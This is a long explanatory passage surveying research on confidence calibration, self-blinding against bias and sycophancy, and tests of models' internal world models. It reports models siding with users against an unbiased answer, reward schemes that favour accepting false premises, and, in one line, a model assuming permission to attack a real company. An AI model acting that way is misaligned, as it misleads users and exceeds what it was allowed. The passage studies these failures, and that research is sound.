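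The researchers show the model the same problem with different parts of the evidence, sample ten answers each time, and record the share that are correct. They then ask the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information. Its probability of choosing to answer serves as its confidence, and training moves this probability towards the recorded share.

SuffiCE uses a logarithmic penalty, but its model can't collapse as the guessing-game model did. A frozen copy of the model produces the answers, and training changes only the confidence, so the model can't increase its reward by giving worse answers.

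In one case, a two-day-old boy has bilious vomiting and a swollen abdomen. The right diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, and only the biopsy confirms it.

| Evidence shown | Share of answers right (%) | Confidence before training (%) | Confidence after SuffiCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20 | 96 | 50 |
| History and X-ray | 40 | 99 | 51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The trained model was still too confident when given only the history, but its confidence rose sharply when it received the decisive test. The same happened with questions that need a chain of three facts. Given the first two facts, one model was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after.

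Across four models and three datasets, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20% to 60%. (These scores compare confidence with a success rate over ten answers, so they run lower than ordinary Brier scores.) Platt scaling alone halved the Brier score in both cases where SuffiCE cut it by 60%. But SuffiCE also raised AUROC by up to 0.16, which Platt scaling can't do.

This skill doesn't seem to depend on privileged access. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the success rates of Kimi K2.6, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did after the same training.

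### Agents that predict their own failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, also from October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. At every step, as it gathered evidence, the agent stated its chance of eventually completing the task. The reward used the Brier score to compare each estimate with the final outcome, and the agent earned a separate reward for success.

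Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent completed about 20% of its tasks, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, which suggests that failing attempts ran much longer. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

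AUROC is also misleading because failing attempts are longer. Suppose successful attempts take about 10 steps and failing ones about 50. Anyone who sees an attempt reach step 40 can predict failure without knowing anything about the task. To check this, Hathidara used a control that scores each step only by its number, with later steps scoring lower. Over all steps, this control separated successes from failures better than the agents' confidence did.

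Step number doesn't help predict success in the first three steps, because nearly every attempt gets that far. The control's AUROC on those steps fell to 0.50, while training raised the agent's from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent had therefore learned to judge its chances of success from more than the step number.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When the same task had both successful and failed attempts, training did not clearly improve its ability to tell them apart. In a second game, TextWorld, this ability improved slightly in the first few steps. A user could therefore rely on the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give it, but not when to abandon an attempt.

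### Calibrated to which questions, and by whose grading?

The proof that RLCR rewards honesty holds for any way of marking answers right or wrong. In the formula, $p$ is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, averaged over the training questions, and both the grader and the questions can change.

Changing the questions caused most of the loss of calibration in these studies. The HotpotQA-trained model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on other tests. The error was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The model trained with the ordinary reward was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an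 error of 0.09, because it tended to state 100% confidence and the test was easy.

SuffiCE had the same problem. After training on MedQA, where a Qwen model was right about half the time, the model was underconfident on MIMIC, a set of hospital cases where it was right about 80% of the time. Its Brier score there was 0.167, worse than the 0.124 it had without the training, though its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75. What the model had learned about which evidence matters carried over, but its overall confidence stayed close to the level that suited MedQA. A developer could correct this by rescaling the model's confidence, but would need labelled examples from the new setting.

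What a model's confidence means depends partly on how its answers are graded. One HotpotQA question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the answer in the key is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. HotpotQA training accepts only exact matches, so this answer counts as wrong. A model trained this way learns to predict both whether its answer is true and whether its wording will match the key. If the key contained a popular misconception, the model would learn to state it with high confidence.

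### Training on ill-posed questions

RLCR doesn't reward a model for questioning a frame. If every training question is sound, a model that checks premises earns the same reward as one that doesn't. Removing paragraphs from HotpotQA made many questions unanswerable from the text, but the answer key still listed the original answers, so the model could respond only by lowering its confidence.

If some questions rested on a false premise and the answer key ignored it, the reward would favour answers that accept the premise. An answer that objected to the premise would be marked wrong and earn at most 0. An answer that accepted it and had an 80% chance of matching the key would earn 0.64 on average.

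Ordinary reinforcement learning can even reduce a model's caution. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that it could cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, refusals largely returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions.

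*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on questions with missing, ambiguous or contradictory premises. Its reward ranks asking for what is missing first, giving a conditional answer ("if the train left at noon, it arrives at three") second, and abstaining third. It penalises unsupported assumptions.

Researchers have trained models on ill-posed questions, and Anthropic did something similar with its impossible practice tasks. These methods reward particular kinds of response, whereas RLCR rewards an accurate probability. RLCR's formula could cover both if the answer key listed "the premise is false" as the right answer where appropriate. Writing the key is hard because someone must notice each bad frame in advance.

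Comparing a model's replies to related prompts might avoid some of that work. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors helped develop RLCR, argues that scoring each reply separately misses failures such as sycophancy, which appear only when a change in the user's framing changes the answer. The paper proposes rewarding consistency across differently framed prompts. Minerva often went along with a falsehood that a question presupposed but corrected it when the prompt stated it openly, so comparing its two replies would have exposed the problem without an answer key. However, a model that accepted the falsehood both times would pass. Consistency training can also make models more sycophantic, as it did in an experiment that Pres and colleagues cite.

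## Two ways to find a model's blind spots

Consistency checks like Pres and colleagues' miss any assumption that a model makes under every framing. If researchers already suspect that a particular piece of information is skewing a model's decision, they can ask a fresh copy to decide without it. Anthropic did this when it showed the evidence from Mythos 5's run to copies without the earlier context. Moving an answer into the user's turn also removes information, because it hides from the model who wrote the answer. Another approach is to test whether a model's good predictions come from a correct understanding of how some part of the world works.

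### Deciding without a detail

People are bad at pretending not to know something. Once they know how an event turned out, they misjudge what they would have predicted beforehand, even when researchers tell them to correct for this. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether language models do any better, using Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025.

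The first task had 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. Each scenario came in eight versions that differed only in the person's gender and race, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards yes:

$$\text{response} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

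The difference between the full and blinded versions shows how much race and gender influenced a single decision, which nobody can measure in a person. The table gives the average size of this difference, ignoring its direction.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenario, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
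| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Full scenario, followed by a redacted version to judge instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Question about what it would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A shift of 3.85 raises the chance of a "yes" decision from 50% to 98%. Every attempt to get the model to disregard race and gender moved its answers further from the blinded ones. Even a redacted version of the scenario didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

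The instructions did partly reduce the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under all three. The two results are compatible because some instructions made the models more likely to say yes to everyone, and the distance from the blinded answer includes that general shift. Part of the shift may come from the wording of the instruction, regardless of what it tells the model to ignore. This scale also makes changes near certainty look large. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 without changing the decision.

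But some individual decisions clearly got worse. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1's odds of saying yes were about twice as high for men as for women. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender and race, the odds for men were about a seventh of those for women.

### One decision, step by step

Unlike a person, a language model can send the question to a copy of itself that actually lacks the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy through the API, the interface programs use to call a model.

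In one case, a photographer had submitted an image for publication. The prompt gave the photographer's race and gender and asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing them. GPT-4.1 wrote a new prompt that kept the relevant details and left out race and gender. The tool passed this prompt to a copy of GPT-4.1 that had no access to the original conversation. GPT-4.1 could then use the copy's reply in its own decision. Anyone checking the decision can read the rewritten prompt and compare the copy's reply with the final answer.

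The models didn't use the tool reliably. GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without them. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 8%. An instruction not to discriminate almost never prompted a call. GPT-4.1's rewritten prompts never stated race or gender outright, but 18% to 33% of them revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. For Qwen, 65% to 78% of the rewritten prompts did. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question.

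The researchers therefore gave each model a correctly redacted prompt and the copy's answer, and measured what the model did next. Both models mostly accepted the answer. Their decisions were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

### When a model overrides its blinded copy

The second task tested whether models side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, over things like an overhanging tree or a shared kitchen, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only their order and which one belonged to the user changed. Putting the user on one side instead of the other multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would support that side by about 11,000 on average, and the odds for Qwen by about 10 million.

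Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user, while Qwen stayed heavily biased towards the user whatever the instruction. The blinded copy's prompt used labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" for the parties. When they had the copy's answer, both models sided with the user much less, but some bias remained.

The remaining bias came from selective overriding. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if the other two figures are.)

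Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they rejected an unbiased answer they had been shown. This is weak evidence that the models did so knowingly. Reading which side is the user's may bias a model toward that side, and seeing the copy's answer may only partly offset the bias. This would produce the same gap even if the model never represented its own answer as biased.

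An override can also be justified, because the missing detail may matter. A copy that didn't know a patient's sex could recommend the wrong dose of a drug. Blinding can show that a detail changed the decision, but someone still has to judge whether it should have.

### Two tests of a street map

A world model is an internal picture of the states a system can be in and the moves between them. A language model with a wrong world model can still make good predictions inside a false frame.

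Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, generated routes between real pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxis and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The models saw only an origin, a destination and a list of directions, not a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

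All three chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. An evaluator who checked only its next turns would find nothing wrong, and would probably find it well calibrated too.

But legal moves can be easy to produce. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program could pick one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, and its move would be legal in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences of moves.

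The compression test checks whether a model treats a state the same way regardless of how it was reached. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. From there, the same sequences of turns are legal for both. If the model allows "east, east, south" after one route but not the other, it has made a compression error.

The distinction test checks whether the model tells different states apart. Suppose a taxi can go east three times from one corner but only twice from another. A model that distinguishes the corners should allow the third turn east from the first corner only. Let $D$ be the set of all sequences that are legal from one state but not the other, and $B$ the shortest of these, which end at the first turn that makes the difference. The researchers compare the true sets with the ones implied by the model, counting a turn as allowed if the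 model gives it a probability above 1%:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reflects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The compression test uses only precision because it contains no real differences. A perfect model scores 1 on every measure.

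| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. Even the random-route model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional slips didn't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

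The problem showed up in use when the models had to handle detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of a forced but legal detour, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-route model did far better, with 74% of its routes still valid when three quarters of the turns were random detours.

The same tests work on language models if the problem has a known set of states. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but its compression precision was 0.21. This means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed.

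### A good map and a lost position

Testing the taxi models only through their outputs led to a partly wrong diagnosis. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-route model and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. At intersections held out from the fitting, they could read which intersection came next for 89.2% of legal moves. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

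The model's errors came mostly from misidentifying its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can be stronger. This happened most on long trips, when the taxi was still far from its destination. Training rides had started 9 moves from their goal, but the trips used to draw the map were typically 32 moves long. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of these trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

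It also raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, including 94 that failed it. In every pair, the model's activations correctly placed both routes at the same intersection. The failures came later, as the model continued the ride. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the taxi test so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't look like errors in the map.

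The original verdict holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position from that model at only 12.7% of intersections. The model did represent the direction of the destination, which let it perform its task without much of a map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. To find out what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of data on a related quantity and looked at how it filled in the rest. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn the force on each planet, because

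$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities found Newton's law every time, so the data were good enough to recover it.

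They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Their training data surely covered Newton's law, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied, much as Minerva failed to use facts it could state when asked. But each model also had to write out 450 numbers, and some of the errors may come from shortcuts in doing so.

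*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With these changes, what the model learned in a simpler version of the task depended on how much of the past it could see.

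When the model was given only the last two positions, the force could be read from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When it was given 100 positions, the force was harder to read (about 0.9), but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse could be read almost perfectly (0.998). The 100-position model had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's explanation, and it predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the Newtonian, two-position model.

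The Kepler model would fail a test for Newton's law, but the test would not show that the model had a coherent alternative. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses because they knew to look for them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can test for a world model only if the researcher specifies it first.

### Large models in unfamiliar worlds

A newer test, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026), asked eleven frontier models to work out the rules of simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. The models designed experiments, observed how objects moved, and submitted both an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The test scores the two separately, so it can catch a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons. The strongest models passed only half the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. Claude Fable 5.2's later success at naming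 missing physics in SciResearch-Eval suggests that models have improved since, though the tasks differ.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five frontier models in 43 small grid worlds. The people did better in every world. They also spent a larger share of their actions resetting the world, which may have helped them check their ideas from a known starting point.

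### Assumptions that nobody suspects

Suppose again that a programmer asks a model to find the bug in a script when the real problem is a corrupted input file. A blinded copy would help if someone removed the claim that the script has a bug, but anyone who thinks to remove it already suspects that the claim may be wrong. A world-model test would need a correct description of the whole system, including the file.

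A tester could remove each sentence of the prompt in turn. A 20-sentence prompt takes 20 runs, plus another 190 to cover every pair. But most sentences in a prompt should affect the answer, so the tester would still have to decide which effects were wrong. The tester also can't remove an assumption that isn't written in the prompt. Opus 4.7, for example, assumed it had permission to attack a real company, though nobody had told it so.

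World-model tests compare a model's behaviour with a complete set of rules, so they can find errors that nobody suspected, such as a street that doesn't exist. Chess has such rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal sequences of moves that would make a chess model predict an illegal move, and they found failures in every model they tested. Most requests to an assistant have no complete set of rules to test against. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users leave unsaid, such as checking for a backup before deleting files. But its authors had to write those requirements themselves, and they acknowledge that the list reflects their perspectives.

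Varying the wording takes little effort and needs no answer key, but the result depends on which wordings the tester tries. Bhalla and Gligorić had Llama 4 Scout choose between two replies. With firmly worded commands, the model was roughly 68 times as likely to pick a given reply when the user favored it as when the user opposed it. Equally firm opinions phrased as questions made almost no difference, so a tester who tried only questions would have concluded that the user's opinion didn't affect the model's choice.

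Asking a model to identify assumptions first also helps in some cases. Bhalla and Gligorić's longer prompt has the model start by identifying what the user is suggesting, and includes ten worked examples. On debate topics, it reduced Llama's sycophancy score from 0.97 to 0.07 for moderately confident opinions. Some of the benefit may come from having room to reason, since the model had to answer in a single token in the other conditions. The assumption was also easy to find because it always came right before the request for an answer. GPT-5.2 Codex's response to the bug-finding prompt suggests that, on harder tasks, a general request to look for faults can make a model more doubtful without helping it find any.

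A different model can catch an error only if it doesn't share the assumption that caused the error. If two models each miss a false assumption 20% of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they always miss the same assumptions, the second model adds nothing. Wiemann and Smith's results are discouraging because the strongest models had trouble with the same kind of world.

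Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether either is. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write out explicit world models. Of the world models for games, 134 of 135 passed a mechanical audit, compared with 104 of 135 for situational scenarios. The paper's method for comparing two world models allows for different names, but the score can still change if one combines two states that the other keeps separate. Two models can therefore describe a situation differently without either making a false assumption.
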